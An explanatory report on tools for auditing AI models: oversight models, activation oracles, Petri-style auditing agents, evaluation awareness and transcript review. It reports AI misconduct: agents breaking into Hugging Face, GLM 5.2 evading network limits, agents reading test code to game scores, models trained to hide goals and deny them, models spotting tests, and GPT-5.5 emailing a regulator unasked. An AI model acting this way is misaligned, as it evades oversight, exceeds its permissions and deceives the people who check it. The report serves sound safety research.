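The plan supports this with worked examples. One program looks for a hidden objective by testing whether the subject model's replies advance some goal and whether the model denies pursuing it when asked. Another checks whether the model treats users differently because of who they are by comparing its replies to the same question with and without an Anthropic email address at the top. For chain of thought, the oversight model writes alternative reasoning that points to a different answer, and the program substitutes it for the original reasoning. If the subject model still gives its original answer most of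 the time, the original reasoning probably did not determine that answer.

The examples show that the format is flexible, but the hypothesis is less bold than it sounds. A program that can call human judges can express almost any question that people could settle by experiment, and limiting the hypothesis to "well-defined" questions excludes most of the rest. It is harder to know whether a given program captures what the auditor meant, or whether a model can learn to run thousands of different programs backwards.

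### Three stages of training

The first stage, mid-training, would teach the oversight model what experiments on the subject model produce. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets a target of about 100,000 programs, each run on 10,000 inputs. This would produce a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens, enough to pretrain a model with tens of billions of parameters. The programs would come from published research. Steinhardt estimates that at least 10,000 papers study how machine learning models behave and that each describes about ten experiments, which an AI assistant could turn into code.

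Running the experiments could itself be expensive. A billion runs of a program like the sandbagging check would need 40 billion replies from the subject model and as many ratings from the judge. Many programs would cost less, and some need only a single pass through the model.

After mid-training, the oversight model could suggest plausible inputs, but few would trigger a rare behaviour. Reinforcement learning would teach it to search. In each attempt the model reasons, submits a distribution q over prompts x and responses y, and receives a score. For elicitation, the reward is:

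E_q[log p₀(x) + log p(y | x) − log q(x, y) + λ × J(x, y)]

Here p₀(x) measures how natural the prompt is, p(y | x) is the subject model's probability of the response, J is the judge's verdict and λ is its weight. The term −log q rewards variety. The formula extends the propensity bound described earlier to score the prompt as well as the response. Both require the subject model's probabilities.

An imagined run in the plan shows how the terms interact. The target is a reply that switches from English to another language although no one asked for the switch, and λ is 5.

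| Attempt | Prompts | Judge | log p₀(x) | log p(y \| x) | Sum with weighted judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for a reply in two languages | 0.09 | −29.7 | −13.8 | −43.1 |
| 2 | Include a foreign phrase | 0.44 | −12.4 | −5.8 | −16.0 |
| 3 | Cover a wider range of topics tied to another language | 0.66 | −12.8 | −5.2 | −14.7 |

The sum leaves out the variety term, for which the example gives no numbers. It rises by about 27 between the first two attempts, and the judge's higher score accounts for less than 2 of that. At this setting, the reward mostly favours natural prompts and unforced responses. Li and colleagues trained their investigators with the opposite balance, which is partly why the investigators drifted towards blunt requests. But with a low λ, a natural prompt that never triggers the behaviour can outscore an awkward one that always does.

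Post-training, the last stage, would make the model usable as an assistant. Language models would write a plain-language question for each program and explain how the program answers it. People would add their own questions and rate the assistant's programs, explanations and answers.

### What running a program guarantees

Steinhardt says that training data of this kind can never be "wrong", because the correct answer is whatever the program printed. This is true in the narrow sense that a record of a program's output is accurate even if the program is a poor experiment, whereas a human labeller can misjudge an example. This also makes the data easier to produce, because if an AI assistant misreads a paper, the output of the program it writes is still a correct answer to train on.

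The guarantee does not cover what the output means. For example, Claude wrote one of the plan's scripts from a paper on steering, to find the direction in a model's activations that separates sycophantic answers, which agree with a user's false belief, from honest ones. The script always lists the sycophantic answer as option A and the honest one as option B, and it reads the activations at the chosen letter, so the direction it finds will also separate the letter A from the letter B. An oversight model could learn to predict that direction perfectly and still be wrong about sycophancy. This does little harm when the script is one of 100,000 training programs, but it would matter if an auditor relied on the script for an answer.

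The check for a hidden objective can also report one where none exists. Suppose the proposed goal is to make the programming language Python more popular, and the tasks are requests for help with data analysis. A helpful model will often recommend Python, so a judge could conclude that its replies advance the goal. When asked directly, the model will truthfully deny trying to promote Python, and the program would report a concealed objective.

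The sandbagging check can also miss sandbagging. If the subject model treats every benchmark-like task as a test, it may underperform both with and without the heading, and the gap between the two scores will be close to zero.

Random variation also causes errors. Suppose a model never sandbags and its ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 20 replies in each condition, the gap between the average ratings has a standard error of about 0.63 points, so it will exceed 1.5 points roughly 0.9% of the time. The test would wrongly flag about nine of every 1,000 harmless task descriptions. As in the search for rare behaviours, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases.

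The plan gives the researcher the code, and rerunning it on new tasks would remove nearly all of these chance results. But a rerun would repeat any bias in the judge. If the heading prompts the subject model to add safety warnings, and the judge marks replies down for them, the gap will appear every time. An oversight model trained on such records would correctly learn which tasks produce the gap, but an auditor could mistake the gap for sandbagging. In the language-switching example, a cheaper judge scores the practice attempts and a stronger one scores the final submission, which helps if the two judges make different mistakes.

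Steinhardt warns that an unnatural mix of inputs in the data would lead to poor inferences. In the invented example above, giving the three kinds of task equal shares would raise the answer for AI training from 18% to 74%, even though the subject model had not changed. The plan suggests generating inputs with a base model or adapting real text, and lists this step among those that still need testing.

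### Smaller models that already exist

Transluce and others have built several narrower systems that each cover part of the plan.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive concept decoder | Activations, compressed into a few concepts | The text that follows | Compare with the real text |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Compare with a known fact about the model or its input |
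| Fine-tuning effect prediction | A training set | The expected change in behaviour | Fine-tune a model and test it |
| Search for surprising training data | A target behaviour | A training set that produces it | Fine-tune a model and test it |

The concept decoder, from December 2025, is the earliest of the Transluce systems. *Predictive Concept Decoders* trains two networks together on ordinary web text, with each passage divided into a beginning, a middle and an end. An encoder reduces the subject model's activations to a sparse set of active concepts, and a decoder uses those concepts to predict the end of the passage. The training signal is the probability given to each correct next token, as is usual for language models, so nobody has to label what the activations mean.

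Because the decoder can use only what passes through this bottleneck, the encoder has to learn concepts that carry useful information. The decoder's predictions improved steadily during training. Some concepts tended to fall out of use, so the researchers added a second training term to keep them active. Without this term, the concepts stopped becoming easier to describe and did not broaden in coverage as training continued, and on some measures they got worse.

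The researchers compared the decoder's concepts with those from SAEs. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, including information that makes no difference to what comes next. The decoder's concepts are useful only if they help predict the text that follows, which is closer to what an auditor wants. But people, not the subject model, wrote that text, so a decoder could do well by working out the topic of a passage and learn little about the model's own tendencies. Training the decoder to match the subject model's predictions would address this directly, but when the researchers tried it, the results were slightly worse.

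### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The training adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. Researchers record the subject model's activations while it processes a piece of text, then insert them into the oracle's input in place of words. The oracle also receives a question, such as what the user does for a living, but not the text.

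*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes one training recipe in detail, following work by Choi and colleagues from the same year. The subject model and the oracle both start from Qwen3.6-27B, and each layer of the oracle receives activations from the matching layer of the subject model. Training uses 288,000 examples, in 4,500 steps of 64. Of these examples, 37.5% are questions about the user, 37.5% ask the oracle to predict the text surrounding the activations, and the rest ask it to predict the subject model's reply or the next step in the subject model's chain of thought.

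This is well within reach of a university group. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports training an oracle for the same 27-billion-parameter model on about a million examples in around 36 hours on a single Nvidia B200 chip. The oracle trained poorly at first because the standard code looked for parts of the network by name, and three-quarters of the relevant layers in this model use different names. The adapter missed those layers until the researchers corrected the list of names.

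Transluce published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* in August 2026. At that size, the adapter accounts for only a small part of the memory needed, because a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte.

Training an oracle takes few resources, but its answers are hard to trust. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those in their training. The answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when the testers pressed for detail, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. A longer account, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that the oracles had some success on tasks close to their training data, but that it was very hard to judge how well they worked.

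Many of the apparent successes are explained by what the testers call text inversion. Oracles spend much of their training predicting the words near an activation, so they can answer by recovering those words and paraphrasing them. If a user has written "after my shift on the ward", an oracle can recover the phrase and correctly guess that the user is a nurse, but anyone could do the same by reading the conversation. An oracle is useful to an auditor when the activations contain information that is not in the text.

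*Telling FIBS* (2026) sets up a case closer to that. Its subject models had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The researchers removed the chain of thought from the record, asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, and filled in the answer "Yes", which was a lie. A pre-release Transluce oracle then read the activations. An oracle that only repeated the nearby text would call the answer truthful, so a verdict of "untruthful" would have to draw on other information. That information could still come from the rest of the conversation, from which a capable language model might guess that the denial was false. The researchers used the oracle as a second opinion on a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on activations.

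They sensibly scored the oracle by comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". In the calibration study, the oracles' stated numerical confidence was poorly calibrated and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Making them choose between fixed answers worked much better for all four oracles tested. Auditors should therefore use the probabilities an oracle gives to possible answers and ignore its stated confidence.

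Better training has helped only a little so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text that the subject model had produced, improved the conversational data, supplied activations from more layers and changed how the activations enter the oracle. These changes made the oracles considerably easier to use but only marginally more capable. The team also released AObench, an open set of tests that other groups can use to compare oracles.

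The choice of subject model creates another risk. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The researchers trained every oracle the same way on Qwen3-8B, varying only whether the activations came from the original model or a version fine-tuned on Taboo, a secret-word game. This work suggests that auditors may need to check an oracle trained on the suspect model against one trained on a clean version, even if they expect the first to interpret the suspect model better.

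Anthropic has developed a related method that includes a check on each answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. A description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction, which discourages vagueness, but a description could still include false details that do not affect the reconstruction. Anthropic released the code and trained versions for popular open models, so independent organisations can use them as a baseline.

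### Predicting what training data will do

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that are hard to predict from the training data. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, and that training it on outdated bird names can make it answer like someone from the 19th century. Only dozens of such cases were known, because people had built each one by hand or found it by accident.

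*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that takes a target behaviour and searches for a dataset that produces it. The dataset should also read like ordinary training data, and its effect should surprise a person who had read it. Judge models score all three criteria. The system searches by evolving datasets through repeated changes, by using reinforcement learning, and by exploiting subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model that has it, even though the text never mentions the trait. After scoring the results again with measures that the search had not used, Ye and colleagues kept 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. Many of them had the same effect on models of other sizes and from other families.

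The automated scores tracked the judgements of machine learning researchers, which is some evidence that the judges were measuring the right thing.

Ye and colleagues found that frontier models were better than people at predicting the side effects. That is promising for automated oversight, but the search had selected datasets predicted to surprise people, so people were likely to do badly. The result may differ on ordinary training data, where most datasets have no dramatic side effect. A developer would also need to know how often the models predict an effect that never appears.

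The collection also supplies material for the reverse task, in which a developer has a training set and wants to know what it will do before using it. The direct method is to fine-tune a model and test it, which for 6,575 datasets takes at least 6,575 training runs. Putting some of the examples in the model's prompt takes less compute and often has an effect similar to fine-tuning. An oversight model trained for this task would have to outperform that shortcut to be worth training. Transluce addressed the question of scale in *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, which appeared two days after the dataset study.

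Both tasks fit the format of the July plan. One of the plan's programs fine-tunes the subject model on a dataset, then checks that a behaviour occurs in under 1% of the training examples but over 30% of replies to other questions. Records from this program could train the oversight model both to predict the result from the dataset and to propose a dataset that would produce a given result.

### What the staged tests would have to show

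The decoders, oracles and training sets already exist, but the foundation model, its trillion-token corpus and the assistant that turns questions into programs are still only planned. Transluce expects the details to change. Its plan lists expected intermediate results, each of which would justify the cost of the next step.

| Test | Scale | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | About 10,000 records; 1 to 8 billion parameters | Prediction error falls steadily, and success rises on easy tasks before harder ones |
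| About 100 tasks together | About 100,000 records; 8 to 30 billion parameters | After fine-tuning on one task, the model beats one trained on that task alone |
| No fine-tuning for the task | About 1 million records; 30 billion parameters | The model beats several simple baselines at elicitation |
| The same, scaled up | About 10 million records; 100 billion parameters | The model beats the earlier single-task models |
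| Reinforcement learning for elicitation | Same budget per search as the rival method | The model comes close to evolutionary search |
| Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | Not specified | Broad training beats training on one kind |

Transluce's plan begins with individual tasks, like those in the existing work on string elicitation and fine-tuning effects. Success on these tasks would show that specialised models can learn specialised jobs, which the neuron explainer had already shown. The case for a foundation model depends on transfer, meaning that practice on one kind of experiment improves performance on others. Without transfer, Transluce would do better to train a separate model for each question.

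The transfer tests are less conclusive than they could be because model size increases from one test to the next. A model with 100 billion parameters may beat one with 8 billion simply because it is larger. A fairer comparison would train a single-task model of the same size with the same computing budget.

Steinhardt bases the sequence on the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4, when performance on a given task often stayed at chance until models reached a certain size. This pattern is a reason to be patient with early failures, but it could also be used to excuse a method that does not work. The plan is therefore to track the propensity bound, which should start to improve on hard tasks while the success rate is still zero. A bound that stayed flat as the models grew would be evidence against the plan.

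No test in the table checks whether the programs capture the questions that people ask. Human raters will check this after post-training, when they should find the assistant's programs and explanations accurate for most questions. "Most" is a low standard for an audit, since an assistant could meet it and still answer a different question 40% of the time. The raters may also be unreliable, because Khan and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly on a similar question.

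In the January essay, Steinhardt suggested judging an assistant by whether its users could then correctly answer probing questions about the subject model. Researchers could apply this standard to models with planted goals, like those in *Telling FIBS*, where they already know the right answer. They would also need to include models with no hidden goal, to measure how often the assistant persuades its users that there is one.

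## Auditing agents that stage whole scenarios

The sandbagging check in Transluce's plan gives the subject model one self-contained task at a time. Some failures appear only in longer scenarios, such as when an AI agent comes across fraud in a folder of emails, or hits an obstacle on its twentieth command and has to decide whether to stop. Auditing agents test for these failures by staging a scenario and playing every part except the subject model's.

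### The audit loop

An audit begins with a seed instruction, usually a paragraph on what to test. From this, the auditing agent writes the subject model's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), makes up tools, and sends the first message in the role of a user. When the subject model calls a tool, the auditing agent writes a plausible result and sends it back, without running a real program. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. At the end, a judge model scores the transcript.

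For example, a seed might describe a test of whether an accounting assistant will hide an error to meet a deadline. The auditing agent invents a company, a manager and a tool for reading the ledger. When the subject model opens the ledger, the auditing agent writes one that contains a duplicate payment. If the subject model reports the duplicate, the auditing agent can roll back the conversation and have the manager add that the board meets in an hour. The judge then checks whether the final report mentions the duplicate payment.

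This takes much less work than building working company software, and the auditing agent can respond to actions that nobody planned for. But it has to keep the details it invents consistent. If it lists a file as two megabytes and later returns three lines of text, the subject model may detect that the company does not exist. If the subject model misbehaves on the fourth version of a conversation, after rollbacks, the audit has shown that it can misbehave, but any estimate of how often it does so would have to count the other three versions too.

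Petri is a widely used open-source tool for such audits. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, lists more than 170 seeds and a default limit of 30 turns per audit. The judge can score a transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 38 aspects, such as sycophancy, and cites particular messages to justify each score. Running the full set of seeds typically takes a few hours.

Its companion, Bloom, measures a single behaviour in more depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios for it, runs them and scores the results. In its published tests, Anthropic used 100 runs for each behaviour and defined the elicitation rate as the share of runs that the judge scored at least 7 out of 10.

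### Tools that came from a frontier company

Both tools came from Anthropic, which launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people outside Anthropic would see Petri's results as neutral. IT Brief Australia reported the move in May 2026. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute and also offers Petri Bloom, a version of Bloom that runs on Petri.

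A small group that uses Petri avoids most of the work of building environments and collecting results. It can choose the auditing agent, subject model and judge from different companies. It can also compare its findings with those of frontier companies, several of which use automated audits before releasing a model.

Such a group also inherits Anthropic's choices about what to test. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran 181 seeds on each subject model with each of two auditing agents, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. The auditing agents and judges came from more than one company, which makes it less likely that a Claude judge's preference for Claude decided the outcome. But Anthropic had selected the seeds, and a new maintainer inherits that selection.

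Anthropic points out that the scores also depend on the mix of seeds. If only 20 of 200 seeds give a model a reason to deceive anyone, replacing 20 of the others with seeds that also do so would roughly double its average deception score. Outsiders can use the scores to compare models on the same seeds, but not to estimate how often a model deceives people. Users can write their own seeds and scoring criteria, but they then can't compare their results with published ones. A provider may also block an account that sends too many harmful requests.

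### Bringing out the behaviour behind a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated with each other and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether alignment testing could have revealed the behaviours involved. The study names two funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the US Army Research Laboratory, but lists no institution for its five authors, so it does not establish whether they belong to an independent organisation in the sense used here.

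They separated the incident into four behaviours: an agent writing to shared infrastructure in a way its operators did not intend, asking other agents there for help, sharing a security weakness with them, and using what others have shared to reach an outside system.

Slocum and colleagues first built a test environment by hand for each behaviour and ran each model in it 64 times. In the first environment, GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tried to get around the network restrictions in all 64 runs and left files in the shared system in seven. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs, and went ahead in both, but in 47 runs it expressed concern that inventing the missing data would be dishonest. A test that checked only for fabricated data could have given the model a good score while it was attacking the network.

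The researchers then tried to automate the work with an auditing agent built on Petri. GLM 5.2 served as both the auditing agent and the subject model, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. The auditing agent received a general description of each behaviour and little or no information about the incident, so it had to invent the task, the tools and the surroundings. It elicited all four behaviours across repeated audits.

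Requests for help were much the rarest, and accounted for most of the cost. If a single audit succeeds with probability p and the audits are independent, the chance of at least one success in N audits is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A researcher needs N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p) audits to reach a given P. When P is 80% and p is small, N is about 1.6 / p. The success rates in the table below are invented.

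| Behaviour | Chance of success per audit | Audits for an 80% chance | Share of all audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3 | 2% |
| B | 20% | 8 | 4% |
| C | 10% | 16 | 9% |
| D | 1% | About 160 | 86% |

Eliminating the audits for behaviours A, B and C would reduce the total by only about a seventh. A fifth behaviour with a success rate of 0.1% would need about 1,600 audits, more than eight times as many as the other four together. By the same formula, if 160 audits find nothing, the success rate per audit could still be almost 2% at the usual 95% confidence level.

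To reduce the compute needed, Slocum and colleagues ran the audits in waves. Before each wave, a reviewer agent, also running on GLM 5.2, read the previous audits and suggested new ideas for the auditing agents to try. With this change, reaching an 80% chance of eliciting a request for help took 2.2 times less compute. For behaviour D in the table, the same reduction would bring the compute down to that of about 73 audits. The researchers tested the reviewer on only one behaviour, so the reduction could be larger or smaller for others.

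The success rate also depends heavily on the scenario. In the hand-built environment, requests for help became much more common after the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt, telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents when helpful. OpenAI's internal model may have had such training, so the original environment could have understated the risk.

The study is good evidence that an auditing agent can turn a general description into a working test, but much weaker evidence that anyone would have run that test in June 2026. Slocum and colleagues wrote the descriptions after the incident, and acknowledge that standard alignment tests don't measure most of these behaviours. Asking peers for help may sound harmless, and few people would have paid for hundreds of audits to find an agent that does it. The researchers leave open how to anticipate such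 behaviours.

### Finding a planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent does the harder job of auditing a model without knowing what to look for. Researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program led the work, but anyone can download the models, the agent and the code. Most of the experiments use versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

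The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model is secretly loyal to a country, and another argues against AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways: training on conversations that demonstrate it, and training on synthetic documents about it. They then used one of two methods to train each model to deny its behaviour when asked. Before this second step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test questions, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The more effective method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

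The auditing agent questions a model over many turns, keeping a log of its observations and a list of possible behaviours. It then submits up to ten guesses, and a judge model checks whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools, auditing every model 16 times with each set, for a total of 11,648 audits.

The agent succeeded in about 37% of audits using only ordinary conversation. It easily found behaviours that appear in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on context. The best tools, which need no access to the subject model's internals, raised the rate above 50%. They use another language model to write a varied batch of prompts, then run the prompts on the subject model and return all the replies together.

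One planted behaviour was to give only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. An agent that never mentions Anthropic is unlikely to see it. One of the batch tools prompts the subject model to write messages as a user would. Because this model had been trained on conversations with Anthropic staff, it wrote messages from people who said they worked there. When the tool sent those messages back, the model replied with effusive praise.

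Tools that read the model's internals helped less. Activation oracles were the best of these. In one of the four training set-ups, they beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours and raised the success rate for opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But their answers were sometimes too general or noisy to be useful, which matches the experience of the testers described earlier. SAEs helped in only a few cases.

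A tool could also reveal the right evidence without improving the agent's results. Agents often used a good tool five to ten times and then returned to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads, or dismissed the planted behaviour as incidental when they saw it. A developer who tests a tool without an agent may therefore overestimate how much it will help in an audit.

The agent would also be less useful in practice than a success rate above 50% suggests, because its user would not know which of the ten guesses was right. With a real model, all ten might be wrong, and someone would have to check each one.

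Researchers plant behaviours mainly so that they know what an audit should find, but it is less clear how closely these behaviours resemble natural ones. In the benchmark, the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in models trained on documents than in models trained on conversations, and the method used to suppress confessions also affected how hard they were to find. The difficulty of an audit therefore depends on how the model acquired a behaviour, as well as on what the behaviour is. A behaviour that emerges over months of reinforcement learning may leave different traces from one planted by either kind of training.

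The Anthropic example shows how this could make a tool look more effective than it is. The batch tool worked because the training that planted the behaviour had also taught the model to write the messages that trigger it. With a natural behaviour, the model might not have learned to write such messages, but the behaviour could also be easier to find, since no one would have trained the model to deny it. The ranking of tools is therefore a reasonable guide to which to try first, but the success rates should not be applied to ordinary models. GLM 5.2's misbehaviour in the study by Slocum and colleagues was natural, but their auditing agent knew what to look for. Neither experiment measures how often an agent finds a natural problem that nobody has described to it.

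### Simulated users in a mental health crisis

Some audits need only a simulated user and no tools. In August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It wrote profiles of 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and had them talk to 77 variants of models from eight developers, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations, or roughly four between each simulated user and each variant.

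A Petri auditing agent invents much of the scenario anew each time, so two subject models may face quite different tests. Transluce used the same profiles throughout, which allows a closer comparison between models and between versions of one model. But testing with a fixed set of users can miss failures that an auditing agent might have found by adapting its approach.

Judge models scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, including people from the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the behaviours. Half of them have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others, such as helping to write fiction about suicide, are more exploratory, and a high rate is harder to interpret.

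Clinicians can judge whether a reply is likely to harm someone, but the simulated users also have to talk like real ones. To improve the simulation, OpenAI and Anthropic analysed their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation. Transluce also had people label examples to check the simulators and judges. The usage data makes the simulated users more credible, but outsiders can't read the chats and have to trust the companies' summaries.

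Recent models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because Transluce chose many difficult cases, these figures do not show how often real conversations go wrong. The comparison between models is more reliable, and a few badly written profiles could not explain such a wide gap between generations.

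The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated a crisis as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply what they asked for. The separate scores are useful here because a single safety rating could let the good advice cancel out the harm.

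OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce access to compare their consumer apps with the API versions of their models. Apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. This finding is useful to other independent evaluators, who usually test through an API and cannot tell whether the app adds protection. But Transluce could test the oldest models only through the API, so the figures for those models may overstate the harm app users encountered at the time.

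The transcripts, profiles and scoring criteria are public, so other groups can score the same conversations with a different judge. Transluce plans to release the evaluation tools by the end of 2026 and may adapt them to cover eating disorders, manipulation and political persuasion.

### When the subject model notices the test

Any staged scenario can fail if the subject model recognises it as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures this awareness in two ways. In the first, judges score how clearly the subject model voices suspicion during the audit, which misses any suspicion it doesn't voice. In the second, an instance of the subject model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and is asked which is more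 realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picks the audit transcript, and would be about 50% if the model could not tell the two apart.

The second measure probably overstates the problem, because a model may identify a fake when asked to compare two transcripts but not recognise one during an audit. The true level of awareness likely lies between the two measures.

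Some of the clues are mistakes by the auditing agent, such as an implausible user or contradictory tool results. Others come from the purpose of the test. A scenario that gives a model secret documents and unusual authority looks suspicious, but without those features there would be nothing to test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic targeted the avoidable clues by rewriting the seeds and adding a filter that makes the auditing agent redo implausible messages. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced voiced awareness by a median of 21.7%, the filter by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. If the two had worked independently, the combined reduction would have been about 51%, so they seem to remove mostly different clues.

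Rewriting the seeds to be more realistic also moved opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, among routine material, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model had not noticed the opportunities.

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further by having the subject model help disguise its own test. For every turn, the auditing agent drafts four possible actions. An instance of the subject model criticises each draft, the auditing agent revises it, and the subject model picks whichever of the two versions looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining actions compete in a knockout, and only the winner enters the audit. The method uses about as much compute as running an ordinary audit for 235 turns instead of 30.

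| Subject model | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | Realism win rate, refined | Change in concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Audits became harder for all four models to recognise, but the best result is only about halfway to 50%. The method also relies on honest feedback from the subject model. A dishonest model could approve drafts containing clues that only it would notice, which would let it recognise its tests.

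The last column shows why realism matters even for models that rarely mention being tested. Ordinary audits hid a weakness in Sonnet 4.6, because the harmful request tended to be explicit and the model refused it. In the refined audits, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it after noting the problem in its reasoning. Ordinary audits also exaggerated a weakness in GPT-5.5, which sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and had no one to consult. The refined audits usually gave it someone to contact, and it raised the matter with them.

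Some of these differences may come from audits that drifted away from their seeds. Audits were especially prone to drift when GPT-5.5 gave the feedback. It took the purpose of the test into account in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour also fell in audits that stayed on their seeds, so drift does not fully explain the fall.

The researchers could also use the extra compute to run longer audits with more rollbacks. When they tried this and kept the worst branch of each audit, they found more concerning behaviour than with refinement, but in less realistic transcripts. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game their tests. Refinement becomes more valuable if a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

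For coding agents, researchers can replace part of the invented scenario with real software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a version of Petri that runs the subject model inside Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, the programs developers use to run models as coding agents. The system prompt and tool definitions are real, but the auditing agent still invents most tool results. In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, this setup raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate on coding tasks from 9% to 21%, but left the other four models at 3% or less. Combining the setup with refinement worked better than either method alone.

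Better wording is unlikely to make audits indistinguishable from real use. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, another project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, found that more realistic individual messages did not make whole audits harder to recognise. The audits were still recognisable from their harmful subject matter and unnatural conversation structure.

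According to Anthropic, Claude models also often mistake real harmful situations for tests. This makes a low realism win rate harder to interpret, because a model may identify the audit simply by choosing the more harmful transcript. A model that suspects an audit is a test could also behave the same way in a real emergency, if the emergency makes it equally suspicious.

Agents that recognise they are being tested do not always behave better. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, GLM 5.2 sometimes concluded that it was in a test of its abilities, and then tried more inventive ways around the restrictions. Some agents obtained the test's source code, read how it was scored and changed their behaviour to match. The researchers excluded those runs, and they do not think awareness is the main explanation for the misbehaviour they saw. OpenAI's agents had also recognised that they were in an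 evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face.

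## Reading agent transcripts at scale

Staged audits are less informative when the subject model recognises them. Transcripts of real use avoid that problem because nobody invented the scenario, but they can be hard to review. A single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, and the evidence of misbehaviour may be one line of code. Independent organisations therefore use language models to read transcripts from real use, benchmarks and audits.

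### How Docent works

Docent is Transluce's tool for reading agent transcripts at scale, and Transluce lists METR and Redwood Research among its users. A user uploads a collection of transcripts and asks a question in plain language, such as why an agent keeps failing a benchmark. A coding agent such as Claude Code turns the question into a short Python script with two kinds of step. Query steps use ordinary database searches to select, group and count runs, and reading steps pass the selected material to a language model with a prompt.

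In an example from Transluce's documentation, a query selects 100 transcripts, and a small model reads each one separately and describes the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two. A second query collects the 100 summaries, and a stronger model reads them all at once and sorts them into five to ten categories. The user can ask for finer groups within the largest categories until each group points to a specific fix. The stronger model sees only the summaries, so it misses any mistake that the small model left out.

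Users can set Docent to wait for their approval before it runs any reading step, and can inspect the prompt before approving it. The reading model can attach citations to its claims, and users can open the cited passages to check them. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) justifies these checks by noting that coding agents may parse data incorrectly or pick examples that support a misleading story, and that neither mistake is visible in the final summary. Citations make it easy to reject a false claim, but they do not help users find what the model overlooked.

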